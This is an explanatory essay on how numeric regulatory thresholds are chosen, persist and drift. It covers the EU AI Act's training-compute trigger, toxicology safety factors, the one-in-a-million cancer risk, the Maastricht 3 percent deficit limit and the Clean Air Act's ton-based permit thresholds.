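# Numeric triggers in regulation: how they are chosen, persist, drift and get revised, and what this means for AI thresholds

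## What a numeric trigger does and in what sense it is arbitrary

A numeric trigger, or threshold, is a number in a law or rule above or below which duties begin to apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) collects examples from several fields. A US business with ten or fewer employees is exempt from keeping some of the injury logs required of larger businesses. A US bank with at least $250 billion in assets faces closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. In the European Union (EU), an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users is classed as "very large" and has extra obligations. Since 2023, lawmakers have also written triggers for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

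The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Two open language models fall just on either side of this threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), with 49 billion of the model's parameters used for each token (DeepSeek, 2026). Ling-2.5-1T, the flagship of another family of open models, was trained on 29 trillion tokens with 63 billion active parameters, according to SGLang's documentation page *Ling 2.5 1T*. By the usual estimate, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train and Ling about 1.1 × 10^25, so on these figures the duties apply to Ling's provider but not to DeepSeek.

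The gap between the two is 13 percent, which is no reason to think Ling is the more dangerous model. V4-Pro may well be more dangerous, since DeepSeek describes it, at its highest reasoning setting, as the new state of the art among open models, while Ling's developers built theirs to balance performance against speed.

### How training compute is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to speed, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second; a week at that rate adds up to 1.9 × 10^20. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 such chips running at full speed, and more in practice because real chips never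 sustain that speed.

Anyone who knows the design of a model can estimate the total without looking at the hardware:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations training takes per active parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model computes a prediction, takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or four.

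The formula counts only active parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some blocks of its parameters for any given token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active. Using the total in the formula would give 3.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times the correct figure.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is simpler, because all 405 billion parameters work on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

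6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU line. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares this estimate with a detailed count that includes the extra work of reading long texts. The estimate is about 6 percent lower than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. The study also describes a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed actually achieved (typically 20 to 60 percent). Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak, these chips would take about 67 days to complete a run of 3.8 × 10^25, an ordinary length for a large training run.

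A 6 percent error is harmless when a model is four times over the threshold, but it is enough to change the result for V4-Pro, which the estimate puts only 3 percent short. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the long first stage. A recital of the AI Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning, and Erben and colleagues report that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, spent roughly 20 percent of its compute budget after pre-training. If V4-Pro's later stages took even a sixth of that share, the model is over the threshold. Heim and Koessler want lawmakers to count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to re-measure each time. Two careful people can therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a supposedly clear threshold, depending on which stages they count.

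### The parts of a trigger

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and subjects whatever exceeds the value to more scrutiny. Breaking this rule down further helps explain how it ages.

Every trigger starts with a *concern*, the harm or condition that the lawmaker wants to address. In the EU case, it is large-scale harm from very capable AI. That can't be measured directly, so the law uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the concern. Here the proxy is training compute. It needs a *unit* (FLOP, with some convention about which operations count) and a *cutoff* (10^25). The trigger also has a *duty* that begins at the cutoff and a *body that may change the cutoff*, which may be the legislature alone or an agency to which the legislature has delegated the power.

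These parts can go wrong separately. The dispute over V4-Pro is about the unit, and a better cutoff would not settle it. Proxies also differ in how closely they match the concern. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and the quantity measured is very nearly the harmful thing itself. The number of employees is a poor guide to how dangerous a firm's products are. Bommasani and colleagues warn against using it for AI, because small companies build some of the most powerful models while huge companies in other industries are only trying the technology out. Compute lies in between. It tracks capability fairly well across large differences in scale, but capability tracks danger only loosely. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for danger.

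A lawmaker might accept a crude proxy mostly because of timing. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A duty that applies during training cannot depend on a quantity known only afterwards. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check compute without seeing the model's design. Both Heim and Koessler and the California group conclude that compute works best as a first filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. On that view, what the developer has to do about any danger should depend on what the closer look finds. A cruder proxy can reasonably trigger only a lighter duty.

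### Bright lines and open standards

Lawmakers do not have to use a number. A traffic law can set a limit of 65 miles per hour, or it can require drivers to go at a reasonable speed and leave the courts to decide what is reasonable. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides it for a standard afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, and standards tend to cost more to use, both for the people who must guess what the law requires of them and for the officials who later judge them.

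Some simple arithmetic follows. Suppose that finding a sound number costs $1 million more than drafting a vague phrase, and that each case then costs $10,000 less to settle. The number pays for itself after 100 cases. In general a rule is the cheaper choice when

n × (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule) > extra cost of writing the rule

where n is the number of cases. Speed limits pass this test easily. Frontier AI is less obvious, because there are so few cases: Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, had at one count identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. The argument for a number has to lean on the other terms. Deciding from scratch whether a model is dangerous takes expensive testing, so the saving per case is large. A line also serves the many developers who are nowhere near it, and who can find that out in a minute with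 the 6ND formula.

This comparison assumes that lawmakers do the work of choosing a number carefully, which is doubtful. A rule takes more effort to create than a standard only if they do. Picking a number without analysis takes less effort than drafting a good standard, but the resulting duties later fall on the wrong cases.

Predictability is the other main attraction. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply work out in advance how it applies to them. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California study, make the same point about compute: models usually differ by whole orders of magnitude, so most developers know where they stand. A number is also hard to bend. An official cannot quietly excuse a favoured company by reading "10^25" generously,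 and a developer that cuts its compute to escape the duties will usually end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the lawmaker wanted. (A published line does tell everyone exactly where to stop, and some will stop just short of it.)

The argument for standards is that they fit the individual case. Any number will catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones, while an official applying a standard can consider everything relevant. Kaplow replies that this argument often confuses how detailed a law is with when its content is decided, and that a rule can be as detailed as lawmakers are willing to make it. The US permit trigger for air pollution, for instance, is 100 tons a year in listed industries such as chemical plants and 250 tons elsewhere. Kaplow's reply is fair for factories, whose types change slowly, but weaker for AI, where the dangerous case may be of a kind that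 nobody listed. The EU combines a number with an open standard, "high-impact capabilities". A model that reaches the number is presumed to meet the standard, but its provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also cover a model that falls below the number.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

People who dislike a threshold usually call it arbitrary. They can mean three different things by this, only one of which is always a fault.

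Sometimes no evidence supports the number. Somebody liked a round figure or copied it from another law. This is a fault because nothing connects the cutoff to the concern, so the duties apply to the right cases only by luck. It also causes problems later, because when conditions change, critics and defenders have no stated reason to check the number against.

In other cases the evidence supports a range but no particular point in it. Studies may show that harm is negligible below one level and serious above another, but show little about the levels in between. Any cutoff between those two levels is defensible, and a lawmaker who waited for evidence that singled out one point would never set a cutoff. But it would be wrong to present the chosen point as a measured one. If the range is wide and the number sits at one end, the lawmaker should also explain why.

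On a generous reading, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is one of several defensible numbers. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given amount of compute. Erben and colleagues see no clear answer to where the line should be. They allow that 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on the regulator's goals, but recommend 10^26 because the lower number catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In 2025, the choice between the two numbers determined whether dozens of models would be regulated or hardly any, since the first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out only in February of that year.

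The last complaint is that a legal duty begins all at once at a cutoff, while risk rises gradually with speed, tonnage or compute. Arnold and Bernardo concede that there is "something inherently arbitrary" about a speed limit of 65 rather than 66. But the same complaint would apply to a limit of 66 rather than 67, so the problem isn't particular to 65. DeepSeek and Ling are a case of this kind, and no choice of cutoff would prevent such pairs.

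A numeric trigger is unfair to those who land just on the wrong side of it, and the unfairness grows with the size of the duty. A lawmaker can make the jump in duties smaller by imposing light duties at a low threshold and heavier ones at higher thresholds, or by letting a company apply for an exemption once its model has proved harmless in use. Arnold and Bernardo recommend both. They also observe that debates get stuck on the cutoff, even though adjusting it is often not the best way to spare a particular group.

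### Two kinds of drift

Even a well-chosen number can go bad without anyone touching it.

*Drift in coverage* is a change in how many cases, or which ones, a fixed number covers. By Epoch AI's count, developers trained only two models with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but released over 40 in 2023. In three years, a trigger at 10^23 FLOP would have gone from covering a couple of exceptional projects to covering dozens of models.

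*Drift in meaning* is a change in the danger or capability that the number stands for. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and then refined this way can do what would otherwise have taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the law would treat it like an unrefined model with the same training compute. The number can also come to stand for less danger, for example when better defences make a once-alarming capability much less of a concern.

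When a number catches too many cases for a regulator to examine, the natural remedy is to raise it, but when the same amount of compute produces a more dangerous model than before, the natural remedy is to lower it. These two problems often occur together. Erben and colleagues say the choice depends on what the regulator is concerned about. A regulator who wants early sight of the newest and largest models has to keep raising the number as the field grows, while one who wants to cover every model above a given level of capability has to keep lowering it.

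## How the first number is chosen

When the evidence does not support one particular number, there are four common ways to choose one. Scientists may already have a convention, negotiators may settle on a round figure, or somebody may copy a value from another law or list. The regulator may also estimate how many cases its staff can handle and set the threshold to produce about that many. More than one of these methods can contribute to the same number. For example, the one-in-a-million limit on cancer risk began as a scientist's assumption and then spread by copying.

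### Safe doses and the factor of 100

Toxicologists have conventions for almost every step between an experiment and a legal limit. Food regulators want to know a substance's acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. Feeding suspected poisons to people would be unethical, so researchers start by giving groups of animals different doses. They look for the highest dose at which they see no harmful effect, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). The regulator then divides the NOAEL by a safety factor, usually 100, to get the acceptable daily intake.

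The daily limit for nitrate, a preservative in cured meat, is a simple case. According to *Re‐evaluation of sodium nitrate (E 251) and potassium nitrate (E 252)*, an expert committee of two United Nations agencies started from a long-term rat study that found no effect at 370 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The committee divided that dose by 100 to get a limit of 3.7 milligrams per kilogram, or about 260 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. Another rat study had found no harm even at 1,820 milligrams per kilogram, and using it would have made the limit about five times as high. The committee set it aside because the study had looked only for cancer.

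Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the safety factor of 100 in 1954. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* gives the reasoning toxicologists now use for it. People may be up to ten times more sensitive than the test animals, and sensitive people up to ten times more sensitive than average people, so the combined factor is 10 × 10, or 100.

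That explanation simplifies the history. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, Lehman and Fitzhugh set the factor arbitrarily and assumed that it would also protect against the combined action of the many foreign chemicals in food. When the UN committee endorsed the factor in 1957, "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary", it added to the list of things the factor was meant to cover, including complicating diseases and the difficulty of estimating how much people eat. If the two tens account for the whole hundred, there is no allowance for any of these, so the factor covers less than it was meant to even though the number has stayed the same.

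Some toxicologists reject the word "arbitrary". *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* calls it a misconception and quotes a remark, usually credited to Aristotle, that an educated person asks only for as much precision as the subject allows. The remark is a good reason not to demand a more precise factor, but it doesn't explain why the factor is 100 and not 50 or 200.

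A stronger defence is that the factor is made up of separate parts, so a regulator can replace one when better evidence arrives. The nitrate committee partly did this. Nitrate is harmful largely because the body turns some of it into nitrite, and the committee had human data on how much. For people who convert an unusually large share, it calculated a no-effect dose of 40 milligrams and thought a factor of 10 would be enough, since the data already allowed for differences between people. That gives a limit of 4 milligrams, very close to the 3.7 derived from the rat data.

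### From the no-effect level to the benchmark dose

A hypothetical experiment shows the problem with the no-effect level. Researchers feed a chemical to four groups of 50 rats and count the animals with liver damage.

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Rats with liver damage, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 7 |
| 100 | 20 |

If the chemical did nothing, chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as two damaged livers against none about 25 percent of the time, and one at least as lopsided as seven against none 0.6 percent of the time. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is therefore 10 milligrams, and dividing by 100 gives a permitted dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. But 4 percent of the rats given 10 milligrams had damaged livers, so "no observed effect" means only that the experiment was too small to tell the effect from chance.

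A smaller study could have produced a looser limit. With ten rats in each group, the same chemical might damage no livers at 10 milligrams and one at 30. That difference is not statistically significant, so the NOAEL would rise from 10 to 30 milligrams and the permitted dose would triple. A company that funds its own safety study therefore has little reason to use more rats.

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed a method that uses all the groups at once. The analyst fits a curve to the data, chooses a level of response, such as damage in an extra 10 percent of animals, and reads off the dose that produces it, called the *benchmark dose*. To allow for chance, regulators use the lower end of its confidence range as their starting point. A small study has a wide range and therefore a low starting point, so poor data now make the limit stricter.

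For the invented rats, a simple curve fits well:

P(d) = 1 − e^(−b × d)

Here P(d) is the share of rats with damage at dose d, and the best-fitting value of b is 0.005. Setting P to 10 percent and solving for the dose gives

d = −ln(0.90) / 0.005 ≈ 21 mg per kg

The data are also compatible with a steeper curve, with b as high as 0.0067 at the usual 95 percent confidence. That lowers the dose to 15.7 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by 100 gives a permitted dose of about 0.16 milligrams per kilogram, or 11 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

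Now change the chosen response from 10 percent to 5 percent. The benchmark dose falls to 10.3 milligrams, its lower limit to 7.7, and the permitted dose to 0.077 milligrams per kilogram, or 5.4 milligrams a day. The limit has halved without a single new rat. (The size of the change depends on the curve. If damage rose with the square of the dose, the permitted dose would fall by only about 30 percent.)

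Neither percentage is meant as an acceptable rate of harm. The division by 100 keeps people far below the dose that would, for example, damage the liver in a tenth of the population. The usual argument for 10 percent is that a study with 50 animals per group can just about detect an effect of that size, while estimates for smaller effects depend more and more on which curve the analyst picked.

Real cases can move further than this. Isoeugenol is a flavouring that fish farmers also use as an anaesthetic. The European Union's committee on veterinary medicines had no harmless dose to start from, so it divided the lowest dose linked to liver tumours, 75 milligrams per kilogram, by 1,000 and got 75 micrograms per kilogram. The 1,000 was the usual 100, multiplied by 2 because the starting dose was a harmful one and by 5 for the seriousness of the tumours and the weakness of the study. *Risk Assessment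 of Isoeugenol in Food Based on Benchmark Dose—Response Modeling* started from a benchmark dose, dropped the 2, divided by 500 and got 16 micrograms per kilogram.

The two limits differ almost fivefold, but the choice between them hardly matters because estimated intake is below both, at 2.35 micrograms in Europe and 1.12 in the United States. The same check is useful for any disputed number. Lawmakers can pick any of the proposed values if no real cases fall between them, but should justify their choice carefully if many do, as with the AI models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

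### One in a million, and the risks of copying

For many cancer-causing substances, regulators assume that no dose is completely safe, so they choose an acceptable level of risk. This is very often one extra cancer per million people exposed over a lifetime.

For *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991), a toxicology consultant, telephoned officials at the federal and state agencies that used this one-in-a-million figure to ask where it came from. None of them knew. One guessed that it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another had assumed that people liked the phrase.

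Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in the cranberry crop, and the US health secretary advised the public not to buy it. The secretary's department then asked the National Cancer Institute which doses of such substances were safe. Two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, replied in a 1961 paper on the design of animal tests. They pointed out that nobody can say how many animals a test needs without first defining "safe". For the sake of discussion, they took it to mean a risk of one in 100 million. Mantel later said "We just pulled it out of a hat" when asked how they had chosen this figure.

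In 1973 the FDA used Mantel and Bryan's figure in a proposed rule on drugs for farm animals. The law allowed no residue of a cancer-causing drug in meat, but no test can detect every trace, so the agency had to decide how sensitive a test must be for a negative result to count as no residue. The final rule of 1977 relaxed the figure from one in 100 million to one in a million. The FDA had asked for comments on the level and received two. The agency described the risk as "essentially zero" and said it was not defining an acceptable amount of residue.

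Other agencies applied the one-in-a-million risk level to pesticides and then to the clean-up of hazardous waste sites, where a level that had meant "too small to bother with" became the target that a site had to reach. Kelly compares this to setting a motorway speed limit of one mile per hour because an inspector might reasonably treat any slower car as standing still. As an example of the resulting costs, Kelly cites proposed rules for waste incinerators that would have cost $288 million for each cancer avoided. Kelly also cites a review of 132 federal decisions, which found that agencies in practice tolerated risks of around one in 10,000.

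The obvious defence of the number is that any such level has to be a convention, because no experiment could find it. Researchers would need about three million animals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one tumour from a one-in-a-million risk. Kelly does not really disagree, and describes acceptable risk as a judgement for the people exposed or their health officials. The fact that Mantel chose the number arbitrarily is therefore a weak objection to it. It matters more that a number introduced as a screening level came to be used as a clean-up target. A screening level can be very strict because a substance that exceeds it only gets a closer look, whereas an equally strict clean-up target obliges somebody to pay for the clean-up.

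The number of people exposed also changes. If all 250 million Americans in 1990 had faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from their meat, the expected result would have been 250 cancers over their lifetimes, or three to four a year. Among a thousand people living near a waste dump, the same risk would lead to an expected 0.001 cases. Anyone who copies a number into a new law has to check again what it measures, how many people it affects and what happens to those who exceed it. Copying is attractive because it lets regulators skip this work, as with the US workplace exposure limits taken from a private organisation's list.

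US law later put the figure back closer to its first use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide how far to limit emissions of benzene, a cancer-causing solvent. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, list the four options that it put forward:

- a risk of at most one in 10,000 for the most exposed person
- a risk of at most one in a million for that person
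- at most one fatal cancer a year in total
- a judgement on all the evidence, with one in 10,000 as the presumed maximum for the most exposed person

The EPA adopted a version of the last of these. In its models, the agency typically assumed that the most exposed person stood next to the plant 24 hours a day for 70 years, so even one in 10,000 was stricter than it sounds.

In 1990 Congress wrote a cancer risk of one in a million into the Clean Air Act as a screening threshold. The EPA may leave a category of polluter off its list if no plant in it poses a higher risk. It must write further rules if a higher risk remains after plants have installed the best available controls, but those rules need not bring the risk down to one in a million. The federal plan for waste sites, also from 1990, made the figure a "point of departure" within a range that runs up to one in 10,000.

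### The 3 percent deficit limit

EU countries are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. The limit entered European law with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set the conditions for joining the euro. It began a decade earlier in France as a way to turn down ministers' requests for more money.

CounterPunch's *How Europe's Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014) recounts in English what Guy Abeille, a French finance ministry official in 1981, told *Le Parisien*. One night in May that year, the budget director called in Abeille and a colleague, Roland de Villepin. The new president, François Mitterrand, wanted a simple rule that sounded like economics and that he could use against ministers who asked for money. The two officials chose GDP as the yardstick because everyone in economics refers to it. They rejected 1 percent as impossible to achieve and 2 percent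 because it would still have put the government under pressure. Three percent seemed a good figure, and it reminded Abeille of the Trinity. The exercise took less than an hour, and they did not expect the rule to last beyond the year.

This is one man's memory of an evening some thirty years earlier, and it has become a polished anecdote, but other sources support its main points. Priewe (2020), in *Why 60 and 3 Percent?*, reports that both officials told German journalists that the number had no economic rationale. The number also became policy quickly. Eloire and Dallery (2023), in *Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux*, mention a 3 percent deficit limit among the measures in the government's June 1982 austerity plan. French negotiators later took the figure to Maastricht, and the Germans agreed. They may have needed little persuading, since the president of Germany's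 central bank had already spoken in talks in 1988–89 of getting deficits below 3 percent.

The economic argument for the number came afterwards. The treaty also set a reference value of 60 percent of GDP for public debt, and Buti and Gaspar (2021), in *Maastricht values*, show how the two figures fit together:

change in debt ratio = d − g × b

Here d is the deficit and b is the debt, both as shares of GDP, and g is the growth rate of GDP, including inflation. At the time, 5 percent was a reasonable guess for g. With debt at 60 percent of GDP, growth lowers the debt ratio by 0.05 × 60 = 3 points a year and a 3 percent deficit adds 3 points, so the ratio stays at 60 percent.

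The equation is correct, but it doesn't single out 3 and 60. At 5 percent growth, a deficit of 2 percent fits equally well with a debt of 40 percent, and 4 with 80. Buti and Gaspar recall that the negotiators settled on 60 first, because it was close to the average debt of the twelve countries at the table. They say that neither number has a solid basis in theory or evidence, and that nobody claimed otherwise at the time. Hans Tietmeyer, one of the German negotiators, remembered only a "rough connection" between the two. When the news site Bruxelles2 asked the European Commission about the origin of the 3 percent, a spokesperson conceded that it was "not really scientific" (*The 3% bar*).

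Priewe argues that the two limits don't work as a pair. A government that holds its debt at 60 percent by running a 3 percent deficit every year has no room for a recession, which might add another 3 points to the deficit. If it makes room by balancing its budget over good and bad years, its debt drifts towards zero and the 60 percent limit no longer constrains it. A better number would not resolve a different complaint, made in the early critique *Excessive Deficits*, that the measure makes no correction for inflation or growth.

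The best case for 3 percent has less to do with the equation than with the fact that governments, voters and the Commission all know the number and can refer to it when they argue about a budget. Buti and Gaspar cite research at the International Monetary Fund which found that the limit pulls budget balances towards it, making both large deficits and large surpluses rarer. A limit of 2.6 percent, which the budget minister Laurent Fabius preferred, might have worked as well if it had become equally famous. The benefit comes from choosing some number and sticking to it, and gives no reason to think that 3 percent is the right one.

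By 2021, growth including inflation was nearer 3 percent a year, and average debt in the same twelve countries was about 100 percent of GDP. At that growth rate, a 3 percent deficit holds debt steady at 100 percent. That year the ESM (2021), the euro area's rescue fund, proposed keeping the 3 percent deficit limit from Abeille's office and raising the debt limit to 100 percent to fit it.

### Working back from the caseload

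A regulator can also base the cutoff on how many cases its staff can review. Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers who can each examine five cases a year. It can handle 100 cases, so it ranks the cases it expects by size and puts the cutoff at the hundredth. Anyone can check this reasoning, and the agency can repeat the calculation when its staffing changes. Ten more reviewers would move the cutoff down to the 150th case. The weakness is that staff capacity doesn't measure harm, so the agency may miss a dangerous case just below the cutoff while reviewing larger ones that don't need it.

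None of the numbers above clearly came about this way. The closest case is one in a million, which one of the officials Kelly telephoned said was selected because it was "doable", or at least seemed so then. Kelly suggests it seemed doable because spending a million dollars to remove nearly all the risk at one waste site can look reasonable to the people who live there. But there were thousands of sites, and estimates for cleaning up all of them ran as high as a trillion dollars. So it makes sense to estimate the caseload even when the number is chosen some other way.

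The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 base the cutoff on the harm to be covered rather than on the staff available. Besides large plants, the EPA has to regulate small sources of toxic air pollution, and the Act tells it to keep adding categories until the list covers at least 90 percent of small-source emissions of the 30 most serious urban pollutants. A target like this ensures that the law covers most of the problem, but not that the agency has enough inspectors. Lawmakers who use either method would benefit from calculating both how much the law needs to cover and how much the agency can inspect, because a large gap between them means that the agency has too little money or the law covers too much.

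### Writing down the reasons

Any of these methods is defensible when the evidence is insufficient to settle the number, provided that whoever picks it honestly records how they did so. The record needs to include the range of values considered, the reason for choosing one value within it, and the evidence that would justify changing the number.

In the invented rat example, the permitted dose is 0.16 milligrams per kilogram, based on a 10 percent response level. The regulator chose that level because the study could not reliably detect smaller effects. A 5 percent level would have given 0.077, and the no-effect method 0.1. A larger study, or data on how sensitive people are to the chemical, would be a reason to reconsider the dose.

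One reason such records are rare is political. Abeille, commenting on the 0.5 percent limit in a later European treaty, observed that 0.7 would have made people ask why, whereas 0.5 is comfortable because it is halfway. A negotiator with a fragile deal may want a round number because it attracts fewer questions. Opponents can also learn from a candid record which other values were considered.

But a note explaining the choice also protects the number, because critics then have to produce the evidence it specifies and can't just point out that the figure is round. An honest note on the Maastricht limits would have said that 60 percent was roughly the average debt at the time, that 3 percent was already familiar from French budget policy, and that the two were consistent only if economies grew by about 5 percent a year. When growth fell to 3 percent, there would have been a recorded reason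 to review the limits.

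## Why numbers stay in place: statutory text and the burden of proof

A written reason for reviewing a number helps only if somebody can act on it. In US law, two arrangements often prevent that. Congress may write the number into a statute, as it did with the Clean Air Act's permit triggers, so that changing it takes a new statute. Or it may let an agency change the number but demand so much proof that the agency rarely succeeds, as with the limits on toxic substances in workplace air.

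### The 100- and 250-ton limits

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds or enlarges a "major emitting facility" in an area with clean air. The applicant must show that the plant will not break any air-quality limit, and must install the best available control technology for each regulated pollutant. The U.S. Code's *§ 7479. Definitions* defines a plant as major if it emits, or has the potential to emit, a threshold amount of any air pollutant. The threshold is 100 tons a year for plants in the listed heavy industries and 250 tons for all others.

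Congress wrote these numbers in 1977. A Senate filibuster had killed a similar bill on the last day of the 1976 session, and House and Senate negotiators finished the new version at a late-night meeting just before the August recess. They evidently had doubts about the 250-ton limit, because the U.S. Congress's *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977) ordered the EPA to study it. The agency had one year to report what types of facilities the limit covered, how much their inclusion helped air quality, and what regulating them involved for officials. Whatever came of the study, the limit is still 250 tons.

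In 1990 Congress amended the same paragraph, lowering the capacity at which a municipal incinerator is included in the 100-ton list from 250 tons of refuse a day to 50. It did not change the two emission limits, and both were still in the official text in March 2026.

So Congress can change a number in the Act when it revises the Act, but it rarely does a major revision. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2022) lists major revisions in 1970, 1977 and 1990, and none in the next three decades. Reed's *Marking Time* (1985), written between the last two, described Congress's efforts at another overhaul as futile and reported that the EPA was reshaping the Act instead. A legislator who wants to correct one number has to reopen a law in which every state and most industries have something to lose.

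The EPA soon tried to adjust the coverage on its own. Its 1978 regulations measured a plant's potential emissions as if the plant had no filters. Filters of the time could remove more than 99 percent of the dust from a chimney, so a plant with "potential" emissions of 100 tons might emit less than one. Measured without filters, the heating plant of a large high school would have counted as a major facility. To spare such places, the EPA exempted sources that emitted less than 50 tons with their filters on. It estimated that this exemption covered 2,400 applications.

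In 1979 a federal appeals court rejected both moves. It told the EPA to count emissions with the filters working, which immediately took most small sources out of the programme. It also ruled that an agency can ignore truly trivial amounts but cannot exempt a whole class of sources merely because it thinks the costs of regulating them exceed the benefits. The problem was the EPA's way of measuring emissions, not the cutoff, and the agency had tried to make up for the bad measure with a second number.

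### Greenhouse gases meet the old limits

In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act's general definition. The EPA then issued greenhouse-gas standards for new cars, which took effect in January 2011. Since 1978 the agency had read "any air pollutant" in the permit trigger to mean any pollutant it regulated under any part of the Act. On that reading, the car standards automatically brought carbon dioxide into the permit programme for factories and buildings.

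Two hundred and fifty tons a year is a lot of soot but very little carbon dioxide. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, so it takes about 4,300 million Btu a year to release 250 tons, or 500,000 pounds. A boiler that burns half a million Btu an hour, about as much as five or six household furnaces, would emit 250 tons a year if it ran all year at full power, which regulators normally assume when they calculate potential emissions. The Act also requires an operating permit for any source that could emit 100 tons a year, which is about what two household furnaces could emit.

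The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), set out the EPA's own estimates of what would follow:

| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory limits |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits, per year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Cost to government of that programme, per year | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need an operating permit | under 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
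| Cost to government of that programme, per year | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sources would have paid $147 billion for their operating permits, or roughly $24,000 each. The EPA also expected applicants to wait a decade for construction permits. States may excuse non-profit hospitals and schools from the construction permits, but not shops, offices or blocks of flats.

Coverage drifted here because a number that Congress had chosen with ordinary pollutants in mind now applied to a gas that the same chimneys emit in far larger quantities. The cause was unusual in that companies had not grown and their boilers had not become dirtier.

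The EPA responded in 2010 with the Tailoring Rule, which replaced the statutory limits with 100,000 tons a year for greenhouse gases. That is 400 times the 250-ton limit and 1,000 times the 100-ton limit. For the first six months of 2011, only plants that already needed a permit for another pollutant had to control their greenhouse gases, and only if they emitted at least 75,000 tons. From July 2011, a source that could emit 100,000 tons of greenhouse gases needed a permit for those emissions alone. The EPA said it might later lower the threshold, though not below 50,000 tons, and in 2012 it decided to keep it at 100,000 until at least 2016.

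The agency argued that applying the figures in the Act literally would defeat the purpose of a programme that Congress had designed for a fairly small number of large industrial plants, not that the figures were unclear. It therefore proposed to get as close to them as it practically could.

### The 2014 ruling

In June 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the new threshold by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, first rejected the idea that the EPA ever had to count greenhouse gases towards the trigger. The agency had often read "air pollutant" narrowly where the context called for it. For instance, the Act requires certain old plants that spoil the view in protected areas to install new equipment if they could emit 250 tons of "any pollutant", and the EPA takes this to mean any pollutant that affects visibility. It could have read the permit trigger the same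 way and left out gases that nobody can sensibly regulate at 250 tons.

Scalia then argued that the EPA was not even allowed to count greenhouse gases toward the permit thresholds. That would extend its authority to millions of small sources that the agency itself said Congress had not meant to cover. The Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency takes on that much power.

The majority held that a higher threshold could not make the EPA's reading reasonable. An agency may settle what an ambiguous term means, but the numbers 100 and 250 are not ambiguous. An agency that lacks the resources to apply the law "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law".

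Officials cannot quietly let a statutory number lapse if outsiders can enforce it. The Act lets private citizens sue, so the EPA could not in practice have left the numbers alone and declined to enforce them against small sources. Even if the EPA had not acted, anyone could have gone to court to stop the construction of a shop whose boiler exceeded the limit, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day.

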